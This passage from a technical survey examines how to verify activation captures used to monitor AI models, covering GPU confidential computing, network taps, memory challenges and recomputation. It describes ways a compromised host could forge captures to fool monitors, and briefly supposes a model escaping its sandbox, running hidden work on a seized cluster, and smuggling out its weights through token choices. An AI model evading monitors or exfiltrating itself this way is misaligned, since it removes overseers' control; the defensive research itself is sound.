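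Processor reports have a field that the requesting software can fill with its own data. A capture system could use it as follows:

1. The monitor sends a fresh random number N.
2. The capture service generates a key pair inside the virtual machine. It keeps the private key there and sends the monitor the public key P.
3. The virtual machine verifies its GPU and keeps the GPU's report G.
4. It computes D = H("capture key" ‖ N ‖ P ‖ H(G)) and asks the processor for a report with D in the free field.
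5. The monitor checks the processor's signature, compares the measurement of the virtual machine with an approved value, and recomputes D.
6. The monitor and the capture service run a key exchange, which the service signs with its private key. Both sides derive K from the result.

The attacker can't substitute another public key, because that would change D and the processor would have to sign a new report. An old report fails because it has the wrong N. For an outside auditor, the service can sign Merkle roots directly with the private key.

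The GPU's report doesn't show which server the GPU is in, so the monitor relies on the approved software in the virtual machine to verify the GPU that the virtual machine uses. Asad and colleagues therefore base trust in the whole system on the processor.

Similar protocols already exist for other purposes. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes one for private chats with a remote model. The user's computer establishes a shared secret with the protected environment, checks that the environment contains a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and then exchanges encrypted and signed messages with nonces. In C8s, a verification service issues a certificate to a program only after checking the program's measurement, so other programs need only check the certificate.

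The key disappears when the virtual machine shuts down, so the monitor has to repeat the procedure after each restart. An unexpected restart during a session is somewhat suspicious.

### Differences between Hopper and Blackwell

| Part of the route | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to processor | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers or directly with a compatible processor |
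| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Firewall against the host; contents in plaintext, according to Gu and colleagues | Firewall against the host; sources disagree about encryption |

The largest difference is in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A large model on Hopper needs a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs in the server. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode for speed, although the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches between them. Software on the host can't reach the links, but a person with the right equipment might be able to tap them. On Blackwell, up to eight GPUs can share a virtual machine with the links encrypted. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them, according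 to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

Published descriptions conflict on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory. Gu and colleagues say data there must be in plaintext for the GPU to process it. Asad and colleagues say confidential mode extends memory encryption to the GPU, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes data in GPU memory as encrypted. Both of these papers come from the vendor Confidential.ai, and neither includes a test of the claim.

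NVIDIA's documents mostly support Gu and colleagues. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, and access controls around its protected memory. It mentions keys for "GPU memories" once, in a passage about shutting down a virtual machine, but never plainly says that the GPU encrypts its main memory. By contrast, NVIDIA's release notes for the RTX PRO 6000, a different Blackwell card, state that it encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. The H100 and B200 have their memory in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to tap.

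H100 and B200 memory probably holds plaintext behind a firewall, though NVIDIA has not settled the question for the B200. Encrypting the memory would make no difference against a host administrator, whom the firewall blocks either way. It would matter only against someone able to open the GPU package, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its threat model.

### The vllm-lens test on eight H200s

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has come closest to testing activation capture in confidential mode. It is interested in outside audits where a laboratory wants to keep its model private and an auditor its test questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already argued that such audits need secure access to a model's internals. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot that ran a small evaluation of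 an open model on a confidential H100 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

Pour Demain's much larger test ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. It captured activations with vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute (the same institute, since renamed). The company Tinfoil supplied the confidential platform, and two of its staff, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*.

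With vllm-lens attached, confidential mode added 33–38% to the running time. Most of this slowdown came from eager mode, which vllm-lens needs because it uses Python hooks. In eager mode, every kernel launch crosses the protected link between the processor and the GPU, and confidential mode makes each crossing slower.

| Configuration | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
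| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The timings in seconds appear to come from a second model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. They report GLM-5.1's increases separately, as 6.7% with CUDA Graphs and 33.4% with vllm-lens.

The headline figure leaves out the largest slowdown, which comes from switching from CUDA Graphs to eager mode. That switch raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds before any encryption, an increase of more than 250%. Adding encryption and hooks brought it to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the normal configuration, though the hooks themselves made almost no difference. This is too slow for a company that monitors all its traffic but acceptable for an auditor who runs a few thousand test questions. McCann-Sayles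 and Verma conclude that simple tools work well enough for such audits.

The Tinfoil article suggests keeping only the hooked layers in eager mode and leaving the rest in recorded graphs. Capturing inside the graph, as DMI-Lib and OrigaMI do, should reduce overhead further, but neither appears to have a published test in confidential mode. The article reports no attacks on the captures and no hashing of them, so its test is evidence only about speed and feasibility.

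### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

To find where the extra time goes, Asad and Grunseid compared confidential and normal runs on the same server, with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Launching one kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, confidential runs took 2.41 times as long as normal runs in eager mode, but only 1.04 times as long when a single recorded graph contained the whole step.

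Real serving engines fall between these results. By default, vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step. At a batch size of eight, this cut the output of a 9-billion-parameter model from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second, a loss of a third. With complete graphs and software patches, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1% for one 72-billion-parameter model in most conditions. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, where encrypted NVLink traffic accounts for most of the remaining loss. The loss was larger for very short replies to long prompts, up to about 14%.

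NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* likewise claims 98% of normal performance. Both sources have a commercial interest, but Asad and Grunseid publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests, and they also report the configurations that performed badly. Servers that frequently switch between models lose much more performance, because each model must cross the encrypted link as it loads. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a workload on an H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher in normal mode than in confidential mode.

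None of these benchmarks includes activation capture, which adds traffic to the slowest part of the system. Encrypted copies from the GPU to the processor reached about 10.7 GB/s in Asad and Grunseid's tests, compared with a theoretical 63 GB/s for a normal PCIe 5.0 link. Using more processor threads didn't help, because each GPU's session runs on one core at a time.

This still leaves plenty of room for a monitor that reads a few layers. Three layers of the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections need only 2.5 GB/s even during a burst of prompts. All 80 layers would use more than half the measured capacity at their average rate of 6.6 GB/s, and a burst would need about six times that capacity. Spreading a burst evenly across eight GPUs would put 8.2 GB/s on each, which might just fit. However, in another passage Asad and Grunseid give only 3.5 GB/s for encrypted transfers to the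 GPU. If transfers from the GPU were equally slow, one link couldn't carry all 80 layers even at average load.

Larger transfers are also faster, because every transfer takes a fixed time to set up. Transfers of 4 KB ran at 0.13 GB/s, while those of 1 MB reached 7.21 GB/s. One vector from the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 16 KB, so the capture library should collect at least 64 of them, or 1 MB in total, before it starts a transfer. At 15,000 vectors a second, collecting 64 takes about four milliseconds.

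DMI-Lib saves time by transferring one step's captures while the GPU computes the next, and confidential mode may interfere with this overlap. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode forces the engine to wait each time it copies newly generated tokens back from the GPU. For one 8-billion-parameter model, these waits alone reduced throughput by 34–39%. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of that loss. Captures are also copied back from the GPU, in much larger volumes, so a capture library would probably need the same change.

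### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shows that a genuine GPU and processor are in a particular mode and started with particular firmware and software. The GPU's report covers only the GPU's own firmware and configuration. The inference engine, the capture library and the kernels come from the virtual machine, so attestation covers them only if whoever built the virtual machine included them in the measurement. Even then, if an engine compiles kernels while it runs, as some do, the measurement would include the compiler but not the kernels it produces.

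The model's weights often load after start-up as well. The approved software has to hash them as they load and reject any that don't match the expected hash. Otherwise, the monitor can't verify which model produced the activations.

A more basic limit is that approved code can be wrong. Suppose a capture library reads a buffer after the engine has reused it. The library would still have the approved hash, and every server running the same software would repeat the mistake while producing valid attestation reports. Only testing the capture code against known activations can uncover this kind of error.

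Code can also change its behaviour after the processor has measured it. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can still exploit a bug in an approved program inside a protected machine. An attacker might take control of the inference engine by sending a malformed request that overflows a buffer. The attestation report wouldn't change, because it describes the software as it was at the start.

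Two projects published in 2026 try to extend attestation to what happens while a program runs. *EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, builds on the observation that attacks on a running program begin with an input the user didn't expect. A small, more privileged component inside the protected environment keeps a running hash of everything that enters the program, in order. The program can't change this hash, even after an attacker takes control of the program. The user computes the same hash from the inputs they meant to send, and a mismatch shows that the program received something else.

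EXIA added 0.47% to the training time of a small GPT-2 model, and between about 0.5% and 18% to the inference time of two small image models. It works only when the verifier knows all the inputs. A busy language model server mixes requests from many users, so the monitor would need every request in the order the server received them. A gateway log could perhaps provide this. But if a user sends a malicious request through the gateway in the normal way, it counts as an expected input, and the hashes match.

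*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *control-flow attestation* to check which code actually ran on both the CPU and the GPU. It first maps every permitted path through a program. It then records the paths taken during a run and sends them to a verifier, which looks for any jump that isn't on the map. Recording every GPU thread separately would produce too much data, so WarpGuard makes one record for each group of 32 threads that execute the same instructions together.

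The group, most of whom work at NVIDIA, show why checking code at load time isn't enough for GPUs. Earlier researchers showed that a buffer overflow in a GPU program can redirect it to code the attacker chooses. GPU memory also doesn't separate data from executable code the way CPUs do.

WarpGuard's checks on kernel launches may be even more useful for captures. For each place where the program launches a kernel, the verifier has a list of permitted kernels and thread counts. If an attacker replaced the copy kernel for layer 16 with an approved one for layer 2, a check of the kernel's hash alone would pass, but WarpGuard would detect that the kernel isn't permitted there. It would also detect a copy kernel launched with half its threads, which might copy only half the activations.

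WarpGuard isn't ready to protect the capture. The prototype runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and assumes that the operating system, the drivers and CUDA are trustworthy. It monitors individual kernel launches, but a recorded CUDA Graph starts hundreds of kernels with one instruction, so WarpGuard would need new rules for graphs. It also doesn't detect attacks that change only a kernel's data. If an attacker changed the address the copy kernel reads from, the kernel would still follow a permitted path but capture the wrong vector.

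### Attacks by people with access to the hardware

The owner of a server can physically attack it in ways that software can't. NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against devices that tap PCIe or memory connections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Recent research has shown that attackers with fairly modest equipment can defeat the processors on which the GPU's protection depends.

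Asad and colleagues point to three attacks that require physical access. In BadRAM (2024), researchers used an altered memory module to break AMD's guarantee that outsiders can't tamper with a protected virtual machine unnoticed. In Battering RAM (2025), a device between the processor and its memory defeated protections on Intel and AMD machines. TEE.Fail (2025) applied a similar approach to newer memory and extracted secrets from protected environments, including keys that sign attestation reports.

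AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks memory modules more carefully. Intel and AMD said they don't claim their products resist attacks like the other two. Asad and colleagues also exclude such attacks, assuming that the data centre's owner won't tamper with the hardware.

For a capture system, losing the attestation keys would be the worst of these failures. An attacker with one could sign a report that names the approved software and the attacker's own public key, then run any other software. The monitor would recompute D, find that it matched and accept every forged capture. The monitor can limit the damage by accepting reports only from listed processors. This stops an attacker from using a key taken from some other machine, but it doesn't help if the attacker owns a listed machine.

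Attackers don't always need physical access. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines, and a hostile host could exploit many of these flaws through software. The manufacturers usually fix such flaws with updates, so the monitor should also check the firmware version in each attestation report and reject any report that shows an outdated version.

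Confidential computing is a reasonable choice for a laboratory that monitors its own models in a building it controls, where the main worry is a compromised administrator account or a model that has escaped its sandbox. It provides much weaker evidence to a regulator or a foreign government, which would have to trust the laboratory not to open the server, as well as trusting the processor's manufacturer and NVIDIA. Some designs try not to depend on any single vendor by observing the hardware from outside. Confidential mode makes this harder in one respect, because it disables the GPU's performance counters and restricts the server's remote-management controller to basic health data.

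## Reading or checking the accelerator from outside the host

A regulator or rival government that trusts neither the server's owner nor the chip makers can't rely on confidential computing alone. It would prefer to use its own separate device to read the data directly, or to hash it before the host can change it.

Most designs for such devices come from research on verifying international AI agreements, where each side suspects the other of tampering with chips. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the basic idea of monitoring the links into and out of the accelerators so that nobody has to trust the accelerators. These designs aim to establish what work a data centre did, so they are only partly suited to checking whether a particular activation vector is genuine.

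### Where a device could attach

The table compares five places, using the H100 where the rate depends on the accelerator.

| Place | Do activations pass there? | Approximate data rate per accelerator | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Yes, nearly all | 3,350 GB/s | None on sale |
| PCIe | Only those that software exports | 63 GB/s each way | Debugging tools that record short traces |
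| NVLink, within a server or rack | Yes, if the model is spread over several chips | 450 GB/s each way | None ready |
| Optical links between racks | Yes, if the model is spread over several racks | 50 GB/s each way | Splitters exist, but not proven at these speeds |
| Outer network link | Only if someone sends them out | 0.0004 GB/s | Taps exist, but not the complete device |

A device attached to the accelerator's memory could read activations before any capture code handles them. But the memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and the wiring between them runs through a thin layer called an interposer. According to Furiosa's *Implementing HBM3 in RNGD*, a chip company's account of its own design, even the manufacturer finds the interposer hard to test separately. Guillotine, a proposed system for containing dangerous models, would use separate processor cores that can read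 the model's memory, but this needs new hardware.

A device between the accelerator and its PCIe slot would receive captures just before they enter the host. It could hash them so the operating system couldn't alter them unnoticed. It couldn't detect earlier changes by other code on the accelerator, and in confidential mode it would receive only ciphertext.

The links between accelerators are more promising for establishing origin. Under pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers and passes the residual stream to the next group. If an operator splits an 80-layer model across eight groups of chips, with ten layers each, the residual stream crosses a link after layers 10, 20 and so on up to 70. A probe trained on layer 40 could read the residual stream from the link after that layer. At 5,000 tokens a second, that link carries only 0.08 GB/s of activations for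 the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections.

The next group of chips computes from this vector, whereas a capture is a copy made for the monitor. A compromised host with enough spare chips could still run a harmless decoy request on the chips joined by the tapped link and the real request elsewhere. Tensor parallelism is less convenient to monitor because the chips exchange partial sums of each block's output. To get the residual stream, a monitor would have to combine traffic from several links and add up the outputs of all the earlier layers.

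Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) that how easily a device can copy this traffic depends on the cable. Links within a rack are usually copper, and a device can't copy a copper signal without digitising it and sending it on again. That requires either a modified switch chip or a modified retimer, a chip that cleans up the signal. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each, and Cankaya expects either option to need at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture it.

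Longer links use optical fibre, where a passive splitter can divert part of the light to a second receiver. The splitter adds no processing delay but weakens the signal, and it isn't clear whether the fastest links would still work without amplifiers. Cankaya estimates that optical taps inside the data centre would cost 0.2–1.5% of the centre's total price, even if they recorded only random samples. A tap between racks would also miss any traffic that stays within a rack.

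Taps on the outer link would cost less than 0.01% because text is compact. An H100's memory bandwidth is about eight million times the chip's share of the outer traffic.

### Hashing everything that crosses the outer link

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the most detailed design for the outer link. The paper, published by an Oxford research group, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. An outgoing packet goes through four steps:

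1. *Cleaning.* A component called an active warden overwrites header fields that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen port numbers. The operator and the auditor generate the new values together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side can choose the result.
2. *Re-timing.* The warden holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
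3. *Hashing.* A separate processor computes one hash over the contents of a group of packets.
4. *Reporting.* The hash travels to the auditor over its own optical fibre. A splitter on the fibre gives the operator an identical copy.

The auditor receives hashes but no text. The operator must keep the packets' contents, and the auditor can later choose any hash and demand the matching data. A secure facility then checks the data without showing it to the auditor.

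The splitter protects the operator, who knows what was in the packets and so can recompute every hash and would notice if the auditor's device sent anything else, such as a customer's prompt. The operator relays the hashes through its own equipment to block subtler signals in the light itself, and another splitter lets the auditor's device confirm that the relay changed nothing. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but neither has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

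In the group's example, each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If two prompts produce replies of 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to record this division because it can answer a challenge to that hash only by reproducing exactly those 150 packets.

A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 GB/s (320 gigabits a second). Most of this is formatting, since a chatbot service may wrap each token in about 200 bytes. Hard disks to store a year of this traffic would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Twelve hashing circuits, filling about 13% of a $4,000 programmable chip, could hash 410 gigabits a second, which is more than the traffic requires.

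The size of the packet groups affects privacy. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and read the replies by comparing hashes. Putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or 100 packets under each hash, makes this infeasible.

Many of the gateway's parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built an active warden from a programmable switch that can handle 100 gigabits a second. But the complete gateway is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues say it needs testing. Their own software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the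 US & China to pace AI development*.

### Cross-checking devices from different suppliers

An auditor can't rule out by inspection that a supplier has built a back door into the hashing chip. Researchers have shown that a chip factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only how it treats the silicon, without adding or moving any components, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change.

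*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a July 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes using several simple, redundant devices, each from a different supply chain, that would receive the same traffic and compute the same hashes. To forge a hash, an attacker would have to compromise all the devices at once and make them produce the same false value. The operator would also need stored data that matched that value.

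Each device should be as simple as possible. Its logic would be fixed in hardware, with no software to attack. It would read packet headers to find where the contents begin but would never interpret the contents.

Such a simple device can't detect where one reply ends and the next begins, so the operator supplies a manifest that lists, for instance, which range of hashes belongs to which request. The manifest is only the operator's claim, but the auditor can test it by opening a random sample.

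For that test, the working paper describes three small computer clusters inside the data centre, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. All three process the same data, and no result leaves until their outputs match.

Cross-checking fails if the devices share a flaw, which could happen if every supplier copied the same hashing circuit. When two devices disagree, cross-checking also can't determine which one is wrong. Cankaya has not settled how a device could raise an alarm over a channel that a hostile government can't block or fake.

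The same method would suit activation captures. Two devices from different manufacturers should compute the same hash if they receive the same 8,192 bytes, so a monitor could put both on a PCIe or pipeline link. No one seems to have proposed this in detail.

### Tokens cross the outer link, but activations usually don't

Even a perfect tap on the data centre's outer link records only the traffic that crosses it, which is mostly prompts and replies. An activation, such as the vector for token 200 after layer 16, stays inside the data centre unless someone sends it out. A hash of the reply therefore gives no direct evidence about any activation.

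If the monitor is outside the data centre, the captures cross the tapped link, and the tap hashes them along with everything else. This fixes their contents and the time they were sent, so the host can't replace them later, but it doesn't show that they matched the model's actual activations when they were sent.

Sending every capture would also overwhelm the link. One layer of the 70-billion-parameter model produces 16,384 bytes per token, about 80 times as much as the wrapped token. If all 100,000 GPUs ran models of this shape, capturing a single layer would add 3.3 terabytes a second to traffic of 40 GB/s. Keeping the captures inside and sending out a 32-byte hash for each token would add only 16% to that traffic.

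The working paper suggests something similar. The operator would add evidence about activations to its private manifest, such as a compressed version of the vector at the last token, and the auditor would later check a sample by recomputing it. If the auditor supplied a fresh random value that determined how to compress the vector, the operator couldn't prepare the compressed version in advance.

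The main benefit of the outer tap for a monitor is an independent record of the conversation. A compromised host that swaps in a harmless prompt and its activations can't change the tap's hash of the prompt that arrived. The tap also covers users who bypass the official gateway, since their requests still have to enter the building.

Checking what leaves the cluster does not cover work that stays inside. A model that had taken over part of a cluster could run for hours on its own behalf and send out almost nothing. Replies can also carry hidden data, because small numerical differences between runs leave some freedom in which token the model picks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 0.1 bits per token of this freedom remain after checking. In a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, that could be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

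The approach depends on data having no other way out of the building, including by radio or along the power lines. MIRI proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price.

### Timed memory challenges

A tap can't show what a server holds in its memory. To check this, a verifier could send a *memory challenge*, a request for the contents of randomly chosen addresses, and time the reply. If the reply comes quickly enough, the server must have had the data close by.

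Cankaya uses earlier measurements to estimate how well this could work. A server reads its own main memory in about 70–200 nanoseconds. Fetching the same data from another server takes 1–2 microseconds, and the fastest solid-state disks take a few microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, the network card's timing varies by roughly 100 nanoseconds, so the extra delay of a remote fetch should be about ten times the noise. Ordinary network software would add much more noise. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has used such a probe to tell one server's memory from another's.

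A fast, correct reply shows that certain bytes were nearby, but not that the model used them. The verifier also needs the correct answer for comparison, which is easy to get for model weights if the verifier has a copy of them. For activations, the verifier would have to keep the reply and check it by recomputing the activations.

Activations also disappear quickly. Llama 3.1 8B takes about seven milliseconds to process a token through its 32 layers, so the engine may reuse one layer's memory after about 0.2 milliseconds. The attention keys and values, which take up 128 KiB per token in this model, would be an easier target because they normally stay in memory until the request ends. The verifier would still need to know where they were stored.

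Memory challenges can also establish that a machine has no room for anything hidden. The verifier fills all the memory with random data that the machine can't compress, then challenges random addresses. If an attacker has kept back a fraction f of the memory, n challenges will detect it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the machine keeps back 1% of an 80 GB accelerator's memory, or 0.8 GB, 300 challenges will detect it about 95% of the time. An 80 MB program takes up only 0.1% of the memory, so detecting it with the same probability requires about 3,000 challenges. The verifier must also make sure the machine isn't fetching answers from elsewhere, by timing the replies or unplugging the network.

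A memory wipe would be useful before a monitored session, to clear out whatever an intruder had left behind, but the machine can't serve users during the wipe. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, which reports first experiments on H200s, estimates that a wipe would take about 43 minutes for a server unit with NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, or 24 hours if it includes the disks. The wipe also doesn't protect against an intruder who returns afterwards.

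### SAGE's timed checksum

Timing can also be evidence about which code a GPU is running. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), a system from ETH Zürich and KAUST, uses timing this way on an NVIDIA A100 without any secret key inside the GPU. The GPU runs a function that computes a checksum of its own code, starting from a random challenge so that nobody can prepare the checksum in advance.

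The function runs on all 108 of the A100's processing units, uses every available register, and reads its own code in an unpredictable order. To run a modified version and still return the right checksum, an attacker has to add instructions, for example to check whether each read touches a modified part. Those instructions take extra time because the chip has no spare capacity, so a correct answer within the time limit indicates that the GPU is running the original code. The function then sets up a shared key with the verifier and starts the user's program.

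In the main experiment, the function ran 100,000 rounds in an average of 0.4941 seconds. The group set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, which rejects about one honest run in 200. They then simulated an attack by adding a single instruction that does nothing, which raised the average to 0.4977 seconds. Even this smallest possible change was detectable, but the fastest altered run took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

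That experiment left out SAGE's defence against an attacker who runs altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere in memory. In the full design, the code rewrites itself in every round, so the checksum depends on the code actually running. With this defence on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak performance because it kept waiting for new instructions. An attacker could use the idle time to hide extra work.

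The group restored full performance by adding an inner loop, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check the answer, which they consider impractical. They have therefore not shown the narrow timing margin and the complete defence working together at a practical speed. They suggest GPU makers, who know the hardware better, could fix this.

SAGE is also only partly outside the host, because its verifier runs in a protected enclave on the same server's Intel processor. It therefore inherits the weaknesses of that enclave technology. It also treats the GPU's hardware and firmware as trustworthy. A verifier on another machine would face network delays, which can easily exceed 0.2 milliseconds. More rounds would widen the margin, but they would also give the host time to send the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere.

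For activation capture, SAGE could at best show that the right copy kernel had started. Its protection continues only if the user's program fills the whole GPU, because an attacker could take over any unused part. Language models often leave parts of the GPU idle while they generate text. SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time of kernels that take more than about 14 milliseconds, but many kernels in a language model take microseconds. It also doesn't yet support software that divides its work between the processor and the GPU, as inference engines do. Ivanov and colleagues see it mainly as an addition to the manufacturer's attestation, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

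### Finding activations in raw memory

A device that could read all of an accelerator's memory would receive 80 GB of unlabeled numbers. To find the vector for token 200 after layer 16, for example, it would need a map from addresses to requests, layers and tokens, and the engine changes that map many times a second.

Researchers developing monitoring instruments for AI agreements tested whether software could work out part of the map from how a program uses memory. For example, a program reads model weights repeatedly but rarely writes to them. The researchers used NVBit, a tool that inserts extra instructions into GPU programs, to make each kernel record its memory accesses, because NVIDIA's standard measuring tools count accesses without giving the addresses.

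A busy GPU accesses memory far too often for every event to be stored or sent to the host. Even exact totals would take up about 10 GB for 80 GB of memory, with 60 measurements for each 4 KB page. The researchers instead used a *count-min sketch*, a small table in which many addresses share counters. It gives approximate totals and takes up hundreds or thousands of times less space.

They then ran about 1,000 inference jobs with different model designs, model sizes, batch sizes and ways of choosing tokens. They used these jobs to train a small neural network to classify each page by its contents, such as weights, stored keys and values, or output scores. On jobs not used in training, it classified 95% of pages correctly. Always guessing the most common type would have been right for about 33% of pages, and guessing at random for about 7%.

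This is a good result for finding large objects, but a monitor needs much finer detail. A vector of 4,096 activations fills two pages, so one misidentified page would corrupt half of it. Knowing that a page holds activations doesn't reveal which layer, token or request they came from. The method also depends on the host, because host software inserts the extra instructions and could falsify what they record. The researchers list resistance to such interference as future work.

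It would be simpler if the capture software declared where it puts everything. DMI-Lib's staging buffer already has a fixed place in accelerator memory, so an outside device would need to read only that region, and the host could supply the labels as a manifest. The host could falsify both the buffer and the manifest, so the monitor would still have to check a sample against the conversation the outer tap recorded.

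## Recomputing activations to test where they came from

An auditor who has the model's weights can test a capture by running the model again on the same text and comparing the new activations with the captured ones. Unlike a hash or tag, recomputation can expose a vector that was already false before hashing.

### Commit first, choose later

Suppose an auditor wants to check captures from Llama 3.1 8B, such as the vector for token 200 after layer 16. The check has five steps:

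1. *Commit.* The host sends the auditor a Merkle root that covers its captures, the token IDs of each conversation and the model version.
2. *Choose.* The auditor picks some captures at random.
3. *Open.* The host hands over those captures and their tokens, with the hashes that link them to the root.
4. *Rerun.* The auditor runs the declared weights on the recorded tokens.
5. *Compare.* The auditor compares its own vectors with the captured ones.

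Committing first stops the host from tailoring its captures to the auditor's choice.

Rerunning a conversation takes less time than producing it, because the auditor can process the finished reply in parallel, like a prompt. Rerunning is often three to five times as fast, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking companies that serve AI models. The auditor can also stop after layer 16, which halves the work.

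Recomputation catches failures that happen before hashing. If a capture routine reads a buffer after the engine has reused it, every hash and tag will be valid, but the auditor's recomputed vector won't match the captured one. Recomputation also catches a host that submits activations from a cake recipe in place of those from a malware request, provided that the auditor has the real request.

The auditor needs the conversation from a source that the host can't alter, such as a separate gateway or a network tap. Otherwise, the host can commit to a harmless conversation and its matching activations. The auditor also needs a trustworthy copy of the weights, which a laboratory's own safety team has but an outside regulator usually doesn't. Recomputation can't reveal a capture that the host left out of the root, so the auditor still needs an independent count of requests.

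A matching vector also doesn't show which model wrote the reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calls such checks "proofs of reconstructability". The checks show that the declared model computes these activations when it reads the text. An intruder could write the reply with an altered model and use the declared one only to produce the captures, like the provider in Liu's analysis that runs two models. A malware probe would probably still detect malware in the text, but a deception probe would be reading activations from a model that didn't write the reply.

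### Why honest runs can disagree

Comparing hashes of the recomputed and captured vectors is the simplest test, but it often fails even when nobody has done anything wrong. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 gives 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) gives 2²⁴ + 2.

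Computing one activation involves adding thousands of products. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the order of addition to the choice of kernel. One kernel might add 4,096 products in sequence, while another might split them into four groups and then add the subtotals. NVIDIA's software chooses the kernel partly by the shape of the matrices, which during decode depends on how many requests share the batch. An extra request can therefore change the last digits of every other request's activations.

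The choice of software library has a similar effect. When Cankaya ran the same MLP block on an L40 GPU with two NVIDIA libraries and 256 tokens, 42% of the outputs differed, mostly by one or two of the smallest steps the number format allows. Tensor parallelism also changes the order of addition, because each chip adds up its own share of the products before the chips combine their subtotals. Pipeline parallelism makes no difference, since it only moves finished activations from one chip to the next. GPU generation also matters because the circuits that multiply matrices group the products differently, with an A100 adding eight at a time.

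The differences are usually small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. Changing the batch size altered individual values by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. In one 8-bit mode, the other inputs in the batch could change a value by as much as 0.03. Software updates can have larger effects. In Cankaya's tests, updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B by 1–5%.

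A single-bit difference changes a hash completely, and rounding both vectors before hashing doesn't solve this. If two honest runs differ by 10⁻⁴ and the program rounds to the nearest 0.01, about one value in 100 falls close enough to a boundary to round differently, which would be about 40 mismatches in a vector of 4,096 values.

An operator can remove the effect of batch size with kernels that always add in the same order. According to Cankaya, an early set of such kernels reduced throughput by about 20%, while the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report minimal overhead for theirs. These kernels can still produce different results on different types of GPU. When the types differ, the auditor has to accept small differences or reproduce the original run exactly.

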